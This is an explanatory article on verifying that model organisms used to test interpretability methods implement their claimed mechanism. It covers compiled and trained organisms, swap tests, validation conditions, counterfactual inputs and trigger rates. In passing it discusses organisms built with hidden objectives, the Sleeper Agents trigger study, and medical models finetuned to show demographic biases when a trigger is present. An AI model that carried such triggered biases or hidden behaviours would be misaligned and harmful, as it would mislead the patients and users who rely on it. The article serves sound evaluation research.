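# Verifying that a model organism implements its intended mechanism

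## What a model organism is and why its mechanism needs checking

In AI research, a model organism is a neural network that researchers deliberately build or train to have a stated property, such as a particular procedure for adding numbers or a habit of recommending Italian dishes whenever a conversation turns to food, so they can use it as a test subject. Model organisms matter most to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers use an interpretability method to produce a description of the organism's internals, then score it against what the designer claims to have put there, which serves as the ground truth. If the designer's claim is wrong, the score is wrong too, and researchers can't tell from the score alone.

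### What interpretability methods look for

A neural network takes in numbers that represent the input, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through a series of layers until it produces an output. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and they change with the input while the weights stay fixed. In most networks, a training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time to improve the outputs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers therefore need only design the training process, and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those mechanisms by working out which part of a network performs which step.

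A component is a part of a model that a researcher can single out and interfere with. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the usual components are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position separately. A component can also be a single neuron or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. A circuit is the set of components and connections said to carry out a task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, represents circuits as graphs whose nodes are typically heads or MLP layers and whose edges stand for information passing from one node to another.

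Observing activations shows only which ones are correlated. To test for causation, researchers run the network, overwrite one component's activation, and see how the output changes. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a language model is run on "the capital of France is", with one component's activation replaced by its activation from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component carries something that distinguishes the two countries. The experiment doesn't test for information the two prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city.

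A researcher assembles an explanation from many such experiments, but checking whether it is right is the weak step. Sharkey and colleagues list several published interpretations that looked convincing and later turned out to be false. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that nobody can validate a method on a network whose true algorithm is unknown, and that the networks people care about are all of that kind. Researchers therefore test methods on networks whose algorithm is known. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes requiring that, where a known mechanism exists, a method recover it before anyone applies the method to an opaque model.

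### The microprocessor and the fruit fly

The best-known argument for this kind of test came from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles, as though it were a brain. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and recovered the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated these three games as the chip's behaviours, analogous to those of an animal.

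One of the experiments copied the lesion study, in which a neuroscientist looks at what an animal can no longer do after losing a piece of its brain. Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Those 385 transistors are not specialized for particular games, although a similar result in a brain might be taken as evidence of an area for Donkey Kong. They implement simple functions such as adding binary digits, and a game's failure without one of them reveals very little about what that transistor does. In a second experiment, they found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although these transistors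 have no direct part in setting that brightness.

Jonas and Kording could recognise these results as misleading because engineers know how the processor works. With a brain, they would have had nothing to check the results against. They called the chip a model organism and urged others to try their methods on man-made systems first. They conceded that a processor differs from a brain in many ways, but most of the differences (one type of transistor, no randomness, complete access) ought to make the chip easier to analyse, so a method that fails on it is hard to excuse. People had also designed the chip down to the individual logic gate, so its ground truth, unlike that of many neural-network model organisms, did not rest on a guess about what training had produced.

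The phrase "model organism" comes from biology, where a few species, such as the fruit fly and the mouse, are studied so much that laboratories can check each other's results. Sharkey and colleagues use it in roughly that sense when they ask which network should be the fruit fly of interpretability. Their examples so far include GPT-2, an early language model in which nobody planted anything. Alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, gave the phrase a different meaning. A 2023 post from a team at Anthropic, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, called for "in vitro demonstrations" of failures such as deception, partly to learn what causes them and partly to test remedies on a model known to have the fault. The two uses have since partly merged. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, define model organisms as language models deliberately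 finetuned (trained further after their general training) to exhibit specific behaviours, and treat them as a way to evaluate interpretability methods. This definition covers only behaviours, but evaluating a method that reads a network's internals requires a known answer about those internals to check its results against.

### Behaviour and mechanism

A system's behaviour is the pattern of outputs it produces from its inputs, and its mechanism is the series of steps that turns those inputs into outputs.

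Suppose two people sell jam at £3 a jar. One multiplies in her head, and the other reads the total off a card that lists the price of every order from one jar to twenty. Both charge £21 for seven jars, and no order up to twenty will reveal any difference between them. One way to find a difference is to try a new input, such as an order for twenty-one jars, which the card does not cover. The other is an intervention, such as changing the card's price for seven jars to £22. The second seller will then overcharge for seven jars and for no other number, while the first seller will still charge £21.

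If a designer claims that the second seller multiplies, then multiplication is the intended mechanism. The card is a rival mechanism, a different computation that would give the same outputs on the inputs tested so far. Neural networks learn rival mechanisms that are much less obvious than a card. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like a clock face, so nine plus five makes two. People might do this with ordinary carrying. The network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards. If someone had trained that network on correct sums and labelled it "adds with carries", the label would have been false even though the network behaved flawlessly.

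This mistake is easy to make because "ground truth" has two meanings. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determined the correct answers in the generated data from the features that influence the model's predictions. A designer who wrote the data-generating program knows the first set for certain, but whether an interpretability method is right depends only on the second.

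### Three ways to make an organism

The surest way to give a model organism its intended mechanism is to skip training and compute the weights from a written program, as the Tracr compiler does. Barring a bug in the compiler, the network implements the program because the compiler derives every weight from it. Training the network further removes that guarantee. Gupta and colleagues note that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, unlike those of a network that learned its task, so a method may do well on compiled organisms for reasons that don't carry over to trained networks.

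A designer who wants a more lifelike network can constrain its internals while training it, which is how Gupta and colleagues made most of the InterpBench collection. The designer writes the intended mechanism as a small graph of variables, assigns each variable to a component of the network, and intervenes on both the graph and the network during training. Training penalizes the network whenever the two respond differently. A low penalty is good evidence that the network implements the mechanism, but only for the inputs and interventions used in training and testing. In the original form of this training, the designer never intervenes on components that have no assigned variable, so those components can help compute the output without raising the penalty. Gupta and colleagues found networks where this had happened and added a second penalty to discourage it. Even with that penalty, an unassigned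 component can contribute to the output as long as its contribution stays constant.

The third way is to train on behaviour alone. Researchers show the network examples of the desired outputs, or text that describes the desired conduct, and stop when it behaves as intended. This gives a measured rate of the behaviour on the tested inputs but no guarantee about the steps that produce it. Researchers usually make organisms out of language models this way, including those with a hidden objective or a false belief. Wang and colleagues tabulated what eleven earlier projects had measured about their organisms. All eleven reported how often the model showed the target behaviour, and four clearly reported whether it had kept its general knowledge. The table also covers chat ability and how natural the model's written reasoning and activations look, but it has no heading for the steps that produce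 the behaviour.

The mechanism seems to matter even when the behaviour is really there. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used seven training methods to produce 61 small language models, including the one that favours Italian food. The training was tuned so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, mostly to within six percentage points. How well interpretability methods could detect the quirk still varied widely with the training method. How often a model shows a quirk is therefore a poor guide to what an interpretability method will find inside it. This does not prove that the models used different mechanisms, since one mechanism could be easier to read in some networks than in others.

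Only compiling determines the mechanism by construction. A designer who uses either of the other two routes has a hypothesis about the network's mechanism, as an outside researcher would, but has better reasons for it.

### What a wrong label does to a benchmark

Take an organism with 100 possible edges between its components, 10 of which form the true circuit. The designer's label also lists 10 edges, but it misses two from the true circuit and includes two that play no part in it. The benchmark scores a method by precision (the share of the edges it returns that are on the label) and recall (the share of the label's edges that it returns).

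A perfect method returns the 10 true edges. Eight of them are in the label, so it scores 80% on both precision and recall. A method that reproduces the designer's belief scores 100% on both.

| What the method returns | Precision and recall against the label | Precision and recall against the true circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 true edges | 80%, 80% | 100%, 100% |
| The designer's 10 edges | 100%, 100% | 80%, 80% |
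| Only the 8 edges on both lists | 100%, 80% | 100%, 80% |

The last row is in some ways the worst. A method that misses two real edges scores higher than the perfect one because the designer missed the same two. Simple accuracy would hide the problem, because the perfect method and the label agree on 96 of the 100 edges, most of which both leave out. Adding more organisms need not help. If the same designer makes the same mistake in each, the errors do not cancel out, and the benchmark consistently favours methods that share the designer's assumptions. For example, a human analyst, or a language model used as one, predisposed to find carrying in an addition network would get full marks on an organism labelled "adds with carries", whatever the network does.

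Labels in real benchmarks can be incomplete. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined reference circuits from InterpBench and found that the listed edges could leave out part of what the benchmark itself runs. The list names particular connections, but InterpBench evaluates a circuit by keeping whole components and all their outgoing connections. For one organism, the list had 30 edges, while Geng and colleagues' reconstruction of what the benchmark runs had 587. The larger number is an upper bound, because it includes every outgoing connection of every retained component, whether or not the task needs it. Still, a label can identify the right components and miss some of the connections between them, and a method that correctly reported a missing connection would lower its precision score.

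A surprising score is then hard to interpret. Mueller and colleagues trained a network to implement a known circuit and ranked methods by how well they separated the circuit's edges from the rest. A perfect score was 1, and random guessing should score about 0.5. Random guesses scored 0.44. A method that directly measures the effect of intervening on each edge scored 0.28, although it had been among the best on GPT-2 for the same type of task. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, and that testing edges one at a time can miss how they act together. Both explanations are plausible, and the figures show no sign of a faulty label. But a faulty label could produce the same low score, and ruling that out requires testing the network itself without relying on the method under evaluation.

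## Writing down the claimed mechanism, its rivals and the pass marks

A designer who wants to check a model organism first has to state its mechanism precisely enough that a test could refute it. "This network adds with carries" is too vague because it leaves out where in the network the carries are, which sums the claim covers, and how many exceptions would refute it. A designer who decides these points after seeing the results can usually choose answers that support the claim.

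### Two mechanisms with the same truth table

Suppose a network has three binary inputs, a, b and c. The intended mechanism computes h = (a AND b), then outputs (h OR c). A rival mechanism computes g = (a OR c) and k = (b OR c), then outputs (g AND k).

| a | b | c | h | Intended output (h OR c) | g | k | Rival output (g AND k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
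| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two mechanisms give the same output on all eight possible inputs, so no behavioural test can separate them, unlike in the jam seller example, where the price card ran out at twenty jars. They differ only in their intermediate variables. When c is 1, g and k are both 1 whatever a and b are, so a network that keeps only g and k after its first step retains no information about a and b. A network that computes h still holds the value of (a AND b), even though the output no longer depends on it.

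An intervention can distinguish them. We run the network on a=1, b=1, c=0, where the correct output is 1, but overwrite the component that supposedly holds h with its activation from a=0, b=1, c=1. If the component holds h, h becomes 0 while c stays 0, so the output becomes 0. In a network that runs the rival, g and k are both 1 on both inputs, so copying either or both leaves the output at 1.

### What a testable claim contains

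The designer has to fix six things before running any test.

| Part of the claim | What it fixes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High-level model | The mechanism as a small causal graph of named variables | a and b determine h; h and c determine the output |
| Alignment map | Which component holds each variable, and how to read its value | One named neuron holds h, and an activation above 0.5 means 1 |
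| Input domain | The inputs covered, and how often each occurs | All eight inputs, equally often |
| Level of detail | Which internal differences the claim ignores | The network computes h; how the neuron does so is left open |
| Tolerated error | The highest failure rate that still counts as a pass | Zero |
| Rivals | Other mechanisms that fit, with a test to separate each | The g and k mechanism, and the swap described above |

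The alignment map is the easiest part to get wrong without noticing. Researchers often use an optimizer to find the map, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) warns that a high score on swap tests can then reflect a spurious alignment the optimizer learned. A designer who knows from the training recipe where h should be can write the map down at the start. If the map has to be searched for, the designer should at least test it on inputs that weren't used in the search.

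The number of rivals depends on the input domain. If c were 0 on every input, a network that ignored c and computed (a AND b) would pass every behavioural test. The claim should also include the domain's boundary. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5*, part of an online scheme for grading mechanistic claims, reserves the top grade for claims that researchers have tested on cases just outside the claimed boundary, where the mechanism ought to fail.

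The tolerated error determines how many inputs the designer needs to test. If there are only eight possible inputs, the designer can test them all. When the designer tests a random sample instead, n trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To claim an error of at most 1%, the designer therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure.

Researchers can find some rival mechanisms, including the g and k mechanism, by rewriting the high-level model with the rules of logic or algebra, and others by looking for shortcuts in the training data. Mechanistic Validity calls for testing at least one alternative circuit and one alternative interpretation, then rejecting them or reporting the question as open. Its example of an open question is a published circuit that completes the documentation of computer functions. The circuit might track which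 variable name belongs to which argument, or it might copy whatever stands at a fixed distance. The published interventions fit both accounts, and according to the site, nobody has run prompts on which the two accounts predict different outputs.

### Interleaving the network with its description

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out four conditions, which it calls axioms, for a network to match the designer's written description. It divides the network into consecutive pieces and the description into the same number of steps. An abstraction function translates the network's activations into values of the description's variables, and a concretization function translates those values back into activations. With both functions, a researcher can run part of a computation in the network and part in the description, which is called interleaving.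 If the description is right, switching between the two should make no difference.

| Condition | What the researcher runs | What the result has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The description, from the input up to a given step | The network's activations at that point, after translation |
| Component equivalence | One step of the description, starting from the network's own translated activations | The network's activations after that step, after translation |
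| Prefix replaceability | The description up to a given step, then the rest of the network | The network's normal output |
| Component replaceability | The network, with one piece replaced by the matching step | The network's normal output |

Each condition must hold at every cut for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, where ε is the tolerated error. For prefix equivalence, this means Pr[A(N(x)) = D(x)] ≥ 1 − ε, where x is an input drawn from the stated domain, N(x) is the network's activations at the cut, A is the abstraction function, and D(x) is the description's values at the same point.

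The a, b, c example shows why checking outputs alone is not enough. Suppose the label is "h, then OR c", but the network keeps only g and k after its first step. The end-to-end error is still zero. The label can also pass a test that replaces the first step. In that test, the researcher computes h from the description, sets both g and k to (h OR c), and lets the network finish, which gives the right output on all eight inputs. The label fails the equivalence test at the first step. Five inputs give g = k = 1, but h is 1 on two of them and 0 on the other three. Any translation from g and k to h must give the same answer for all five, so it is wrong on at least two of the eight inputs, an error of at least 25%.

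The replacement passed because the concretization function computed part of the mechanism, an OR. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a network computes 1/x at a point where the description has x. Swap tests can't distinguish the two. The four conditions can if the translations must be linear, but not if they may compute reciprocals. The alignment map should therefore specify how much computation a translation may do.

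Checking each component separately is not enough either, because small errors can add up. If each step is wrong on 2% of inputs, the component checks guarantee only that the error rate after i steps is at most 2i%, which reaches 100% at fifty steps. The prefix conditions measure the accumulated error directly.

### Palumbo and colleagues' test on a 2-SAT network

Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to a two-layer transformer they trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has an assignment of true and false to its variables that satisfies every clause. Each clause joins two variables, or their negations, with OR. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the first layer parses the formula into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer check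 whether particular assignments satisfy it. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons responds strongly enough.

The parsing step matched the network on every test formula when Palumbo and colleagues ignored the order of the two halves of a clause. When they required the order to match too, the error rose to about 85%. Ignoring the order is reasonable, since "x or y" means the same as "y or x", but the result depends on that choice, so the claim should include the level of detail at which the mechanism has to match.

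They tried two descriptions of the 34 neurons. The simpler one gave each neuron a list of assignments, any of which would activate it. The more detailed one used small decision trees, which could also include assignments that suppress the neuron. The simple description got the pattern of active neurons wrong on about 31% of formulas, and the detailed one on about 18%. But when they substituted each description for the first two pieces of the network, the simple one changed the output on only 0.3% of formulas and the detailed one on 1.3%. Someone comparing only outputs would therefore have chosen the description that matched the neurons less well. Whether an 18% error rate is good enough depends on how much error is tolerated, which the conditions don't specify.

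To show what component checks miss, Palumbo and colleagues changed the description's first step so that it replaced each clause with a random one 1% of the time. The component errors for the later steps did not change, because those checks start from the network's own activations, but the prefix error at the final output rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

Palumbo and colleagues consider these conditions necessary but don't claim they are always sufficient. In a network with parallel branches, two components may do the same work. If the description is wrong about both, replacing one at a time can miss the mistake because the other compensates. Palumbo and colleagues sketch a stronger condition that involves replacing several components at once, but say nobody can yet evaluate it efficiently.

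### Two proposals for stating the claim

Two position papers from 2026 address how to word the claim. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want researchers to state the estimand (the exact quantity the claim is about), the interventions that would measure it, and the equivalence class (the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart).

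In the example, the estimand could be interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps of the h neuron, over all pairs of inputs, after which the network gives the output the high-level model predicts. Before any swap, the equivalence class contains both the intended mechanism and its rival, since both fit all eight outputs. The swap described earlier removes one of them. Networks that compute the same h by different arithmetic remain in the class, and the claim should include this limitation.

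Joshi and colleagues sort evidence into three levels: correlations, the effects of interventions, and statements about what would have happened on one particular input. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. The study took verbs such as "encodes" in their usual sense, though some researchers use them loosely, so it measures wording and not how many findings are false. Wording still matters when a designer labels a mechanism. If changing some components changes the output, that shows they are one way to control the behaviour, but calling them "the circuit" claims they are the only way.

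In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) propose writing the claim as pass/fail rules that any circuit must satisfy to solve the task reliably. They finetuned two copies of a small language model to turn English requests into database queries. The requests used synonyms for the column names, so a model was meant to look up the real names in the prompt's description of the database (the schema). One copy was finetuned with the schema and the other without it. The second copy still got 93.5% of table and column names right without a schema, evidently from patterns in the training data.

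Their test has three rules. Changing a word in the schema must shift the model's preference between two answers by a set amount. Restoring the original activation at that word in a single layer must recover at least 90% of the shift. The same layer must also work across examples. The copy trained with schemas passed all three rules on 76 of 100 test pairs, and the copy trained without schemas passed on 59.

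A gap of 17 points is some evidence that the rules detect the difference, but 59 is a high score for a model trained without schemas. Habibi and colleagues set thresholds for each example but no overall pass rate, and a designer who required only half the examples to pass would have certified both models. A behavioural test separates them better. When the schema is removed, the copy trained on schemas falls from 99.1% of names correct to 40.4%. The second rule is also doubtful as a requirement for every correct circuit, since a model could use the schema properly through several layers at once and still fail the rule.

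Rules like these are most useful for catching bad organisms early. In the a, b, c example, any correct circuit must satisfy the rule that changing c from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. That rule would expose a badly trained network, but the intended mechanism and its rival both satisfy it, so distinguishing them requires a rule about h.

### Why pass marks come first

If nobody has set a pass mark, a designer can call 91% on the swap test a success, perhaps explaining the shortfall as noise in the network, and could do the same with 84%. McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that a claim that misses a limit set in advance has failed in a specific way and cannot be quietly replaced by a weaker one. Bugaud reports in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses about small recurrent networks failed against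 preregistered thresholds.

A pass mark is useful only if the claim could miss it. McCann set four limits for a description of how a small transformer tracks nested brackets. The first was on the difference between the description's weights and the network's, which had to be zero because McCann built the description from the trained network's own weights. Two more required a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and measured effects of interventions, but the prediction method was mathematically equivalent to the measurement. The network could miss only the fourth limit, on output errors, and it did, with an error 1.74 times the allowed value. When McCann used the same description to predict effects in separately trained networks, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69. McCann reports all of this and warns readers not to count the automatic passes as evidence.

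A pass mark set early can still be wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) acknowledges that thresholds in its evaluation scheme may lack theoretical grounding and will need calibrating by experiment, and Habibi and colleagues want to calibrate theirs on tasks whose mechanisms are known. This is easy for the example. The designer can hand-build one network that computes h and another that computes g and k, label both "h, then OR c", and run the planned checks on them. A usable pass mark accepts the network that computes h and rejects the other.

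### The order of checks and what to do after each

It makes sense to run the cheap checks first, because an early failure saves the cost of the later ones.

1. On paper, confirm that every listed rival predicts a different result from the intended mechanism in at least one planned test.
2. Test behaviour, including inputs chosen to separate the rivals that behave differently. The example needs eight runs.
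3. Read the activations from those same runs and compare them with the values the high-level model predicts.
4. Ablate the claimed components, which takes another eight runs for each component.
5. Swap activations between inputs. With eight inputs to run and eight to copy from, this takes 64 runs for each component. With twenty input bits there would be about a trillion pairs, so the designer would have to sample.
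6. Replace parts of the network with the description, or compare the network with a compiled or hand-built reference. These checks can cost the most, because someone has to construct the translations or the reference.

Passing a resource-intensive check doesn't cancel a failure on a less intensive one. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* applies a weakest-link rule, under which the least secure kind of evidence limits the grade of the whole claim. It also distinguishes "underdetermined", where several accounts fit equally well, from "disconfirmed", where a prediction has failed. A designer needs the same distinction because the two verdicts call for different decisions.

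| Outcome | Decision |
|---|---|
| The intended mechanism meets every pass mark, and each rival fails at least one test | Accept the organism, for the stated domain and level of detail |
| It meets them on only part of the domain, or only in less detail | Narrow the claim |
| Two mechanisms survive every test | Narrow the claim to what they share, or find a test that separates them |
| The intended mechanism fails, and a rival meets every pass mark | Relabel the organism with the rival |
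| The behaviour is right, but no listed mechanism passes | Retrain, with more constraint on the internals |
| Retraining keeps failing, or costs too much | Discard the organism as ground truth for a mechanism |

Narrowing a claim is legitimate if the designer records that the original claim failed and tests the narrower one on fresh inputs. McCann's limits are meant to prevent narrowing without these steps. The narrower claim can also contain very little. If the h mechanism and its rival both survived, the designer could claim only the truth table they share, which doesn't provide ground truth about the model's internals.

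A relabelled organism needs to be tested on fresh inputs, because the designer chose the new label after seeing the old results. The new label must not come from the interpretability method that the organism will later be used to evaluate. A retrained organism is a new network, so all the checks must be repeated. A discarded organism may still be useful to researchers who study only its behaviour.

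## Testing behaviour with counterfactual inputs

A designer needs a counterfactual input suite, which contains inputs on which the intended mechanism and its alternatives would produce different outputs. An ordinary test set often can't distinguish between these mechanisms.

### Building the suite

Suppose a designer trains a network to decide whether a string of brackets is balanced, meaning that every opening bracket has its own closing bracket later in the string. The intended mechanism reads from left to right and tracks the depth, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. It rejects the string if the depth ever drops below zero or doesn't finish at zero. A rival mechanism counts both kinds of bracket and accepts the string if the totals match.

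The designer makes the unbalanced training examples by taking balanced strings and flipping one bracket. In a ten-character string, this leaves six brackets of one kind and four of the other, so counting brackets gives the right answer on every training example. The same is true of every test example from the same generator, so even a million of them would not reveal that a model was only counting.

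A minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the feature the mechanism should use, can distinguish a network that tracks bracket depth from one that only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. For example, `()()` and `())(` contain the same characters, with only the last two swapped. The intended mechanism rejects `())(` because the depth falls below zero at the third bracket, while counting accepts both strings. The suite also needs pairs that differ only in an irrelevant feature. `()(())` and `(())()` contain the same two balanced groups in a different order, so if the network accepts only one of them, its label is wrong or incomplete.

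A network that uses a stricter shortcut can still classify that minimal pair correctly. It might count the brackets and also check that the string starts with an opening bracket and ends with a closing one. It would then correctly reject `())(` but wrongly accept `())(()`. The simplest way to find such inputs is to write the intended mechanism and the rival as short programs, run both on many strings, and keep the strings on which their outputs differ. Of the 1,024 possible strings of ten brackets, counting alone gives the wrong answer on 210, and counting with the check on both ends gives the wrong answer on 28.

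Only 42 strings of ten brackets are balanced, so a network could memorise them all. To test for memorisation, the designer has to withhold some of the 42 from training, preferably a whole type, such as the eight strings that nest brackets at least four deep. Withholding strings at random is a weak test because the network may have trained on very similar ones.

Inputs outside the training distribution, such as strings of twenty brackets, are also hard to answer from memory, so success on them is good evidence of a general rule. Failure is harder to interpret because many transformers learn a separate vector for each position, and training on ten brackets never adjusts the vector for position eleven. Such a network could track depth perfectly at ten brackets and still fail at twenty. If the network fails, the designer should limit the claim to strings of ten brackets and use other inputs to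 decide between the mechanisms.

Designers of language-model organisms can have another language model write the pairs, but they need to check the results. In *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), six models wrote 900 altered versions of clinical questions, each meant to change the answer with a minimal edit. Only 228, about 25%, were valid. Of the 672 failures, 385 didn't change the answer in the required way, and 175 changed more of the case than necessary. Changing the answer to a clinical question is harder than swapping one word, so these figures may overstate the problem for simpler pairs. Even so, an extra edit spoils any minimal pair, because the network may be responding to that edit.

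### How many inputs are enough

If an organism fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent random inputs is (1 − p)^n. The 3/n rule comes from setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for p, which gives about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, with a failure rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 inputs is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

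The same formula gives the chance of missing a rival that differs from the intended mechanism on a share p of inputs.

| Share of inputs on which the rival differs | Chance of missing it in 100 random inputs | Chance of missing it in 300 | Random inputs needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (counting plus the check on both ends) | 6% | 0.02% | 109 |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 299 |
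| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 29,956 |

A designer who has already thought of a rival mechanism can test for it with far fewer inputs than random testing needs. If the network always gives the same output for the same string, one run on `())(()` is enough to rule out the shortcut that checks both ends. If the network makes occasional mistakes, twenty such strings would be enough, since a network using the shortcut would get nearly all of them wrong. Chosen inputs work equally well for a rival that differs from the intended mechanism on one input in ten thousand, where random testing would take about 30,000 runs. Random inputs are still worth including because they can expose rivals that nobody listed.

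The designer should report accuracy on the targeted inputs separately. An organism that is right on 900 random inputs and wrong on all 100 targeted ones has an overall accuracy of 90%, even though it gave the rival mechanism's answer every time the two mechanisms' answers differed.

The formula also assumes independent inputs. Suppose a designer writes 300 prompts by filling in ten sentence templates thirty times each. If the organism's failures depend on the template, the designer has effectively run only ten trials, and seeing no failures only bounds the share of templates that cause failures below about 26%. Even with independent inputs, the bound applies only to the distribution they were drawn from. In the bracket example, testing 300 strings from the designer's generator doesn't show how the organism handles `())(`.

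### Behaviour with and without the trigger

Many organisms have a conditional behaviour, which they should show if and only if the input contains some feature, called the trigger. Wang and colleagues measure this with two rates. The target-behaviour rate, r, is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the organism shows the behaviour. The counterfactual rate, r_c, is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it shows the behaviour. For r_c to be informative, the inputs without the trigger should otherwise match those with it.

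| r | r_c | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | A conditional rule: the organism responds to the trigger or to something that comes with it |
| High | High | An unconditional habit: the organism shows the behaviour whether or not the trigger is there |
| Low | Low | Failed installation: training did not produce the behaviour, or damaged the model so much that it rarely answers |
| Low | High | A reversed rule, perhaps because someone swapped the labels in the training data |

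A designer who measures only r can't tell whether the model's behaviour depends on the quirk's condition. For example, a model that recommends Italian food in every conversation has a perfect r for the quirk "recommends Italian food when asked about dinner".

Both rates need a baseline from the original model, because the target answer is sometimes the correct answer. If the original model already gives it on 25% of inputs without the trigger, an r_c of 25% is not evidence of a leak.

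When every input with the trigger is paired with an otherwise identical input without it, the designer should also look at the individual pairs. Suppose the behaviour appears in 60% of inputs with the trigger (r) and 30% of inputs without it (r_c). In one organism, removing the trigger might stop the behaviour in 30% of pairs and never start it. In another, removing the trigger might stop the behaviour in 60% of pairs and start it in the other 30% needed to give the same r_c. The second organism then does the opposite of what its label predicts in 30% of pairs, even though both organisms have the same rates.

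### The clinical organisms

Wang and colleagues use these rates as one part of validating an organism. They want an organism to show the behaviour, keep the abilities of the model it came from, and produce natural outputs. They measure ability with tests of general knowledge and chat quality. For naturalness, they check whether a language model can tell the organism's written reasoning from the original model's, and whether the purpose of the training can be inferred from the change in activations on ordinary web text.

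Their table of eleven earlier projects has no column for r_c. They credit one project, *Sleeper Agents*, with testing its hidden behaviour both with and without the trigger. For the others, the table doesn't show whether a high rate came from a conditional rule or a habit. The table also lists no project as clearly reporting chat quality, and only one as clearly reporting how natural the model's reasoning looked.

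To apply the scheme, Wang and colleagues trained organisms with biases in medical reasoning, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a pool of 17,435 multiple-choice medical questions. The three biases were to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, to choose aggressive treatment when the patient is young, and to choose a low dose when the patient is Asian. For each bias, they generated 1,500 training questions with the trigger and 500 without it, and rewarded the biased answer only when the trigger was present. They then tested each organism on 50 questions of each kind, taken from the pool with some edits.

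| Bias | r and r_c in the original model | Pass marks | Candidates that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, rheumatoid arthritis | 4.4%, 2.4% | r at least 75%, r_c at most 5% | 59 of 162 |
| Young, aggressive treatment | 29.6%, 22.8% | r at least 60%, r_c at most 30% | 43 of 279 |
| Asian, low dose | 25.6%, 24.4% | r at least 60%, r_c at most 30% | 61 of 162 |

The looser limits on r_c for age and race make sense because the biased answer is often medically correct. Among the test questions without the trigger, it is correct in roughly a quarter of the age questions and a third of the race questions, but only a tenth of the gender questions. A question can distinguish a biased organism from a competent one only if the biased answer is wrong.

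Only 163 of the 603 candidates passed, which is a good reason to measure both rates. The others failed in different ways. Several batches used preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. In one batch of twelve age-bias organisms, r averaged 62.7%, above the pass mark, but r_c averaged 33.7%, above the limit of 5%, and only two organisms passed. A batch of gender-bias organisms also exceeded the limit, with an average r_c of 8.3%, so the behaviour sometimes appeared with patients who weren't women.

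A low r_c can also result from unreadable responses rather than restraint. In one batch of race-bias organisms, r_c averaged 11.0%, well below the original model's 24.4%, but r was only 17.0% and 70.3% of the responses contained no readable answer. Some of these organisms repeated a single word or stopped after a few words. A designer should therefore report the share of unreadable responses alongside both rates.

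Fifty questions per set is a small sample. If an organism shows the bias on 30 of 50 questions, its true rate could be between about 46% and 72%. Fifty questions are also too few to confirm the 5% limit for the gender bias, since even zero biased answers leaves a true rate of up to 5.8% possible at 95% confidence. Some of the organisms selected from the hundreds of candidates probably passed by luck, because an organism with a true r_c of 35% has about a 28% chance of scoring 30% or lower. Retesting the 163 passers on fresh questions would remove many of these.

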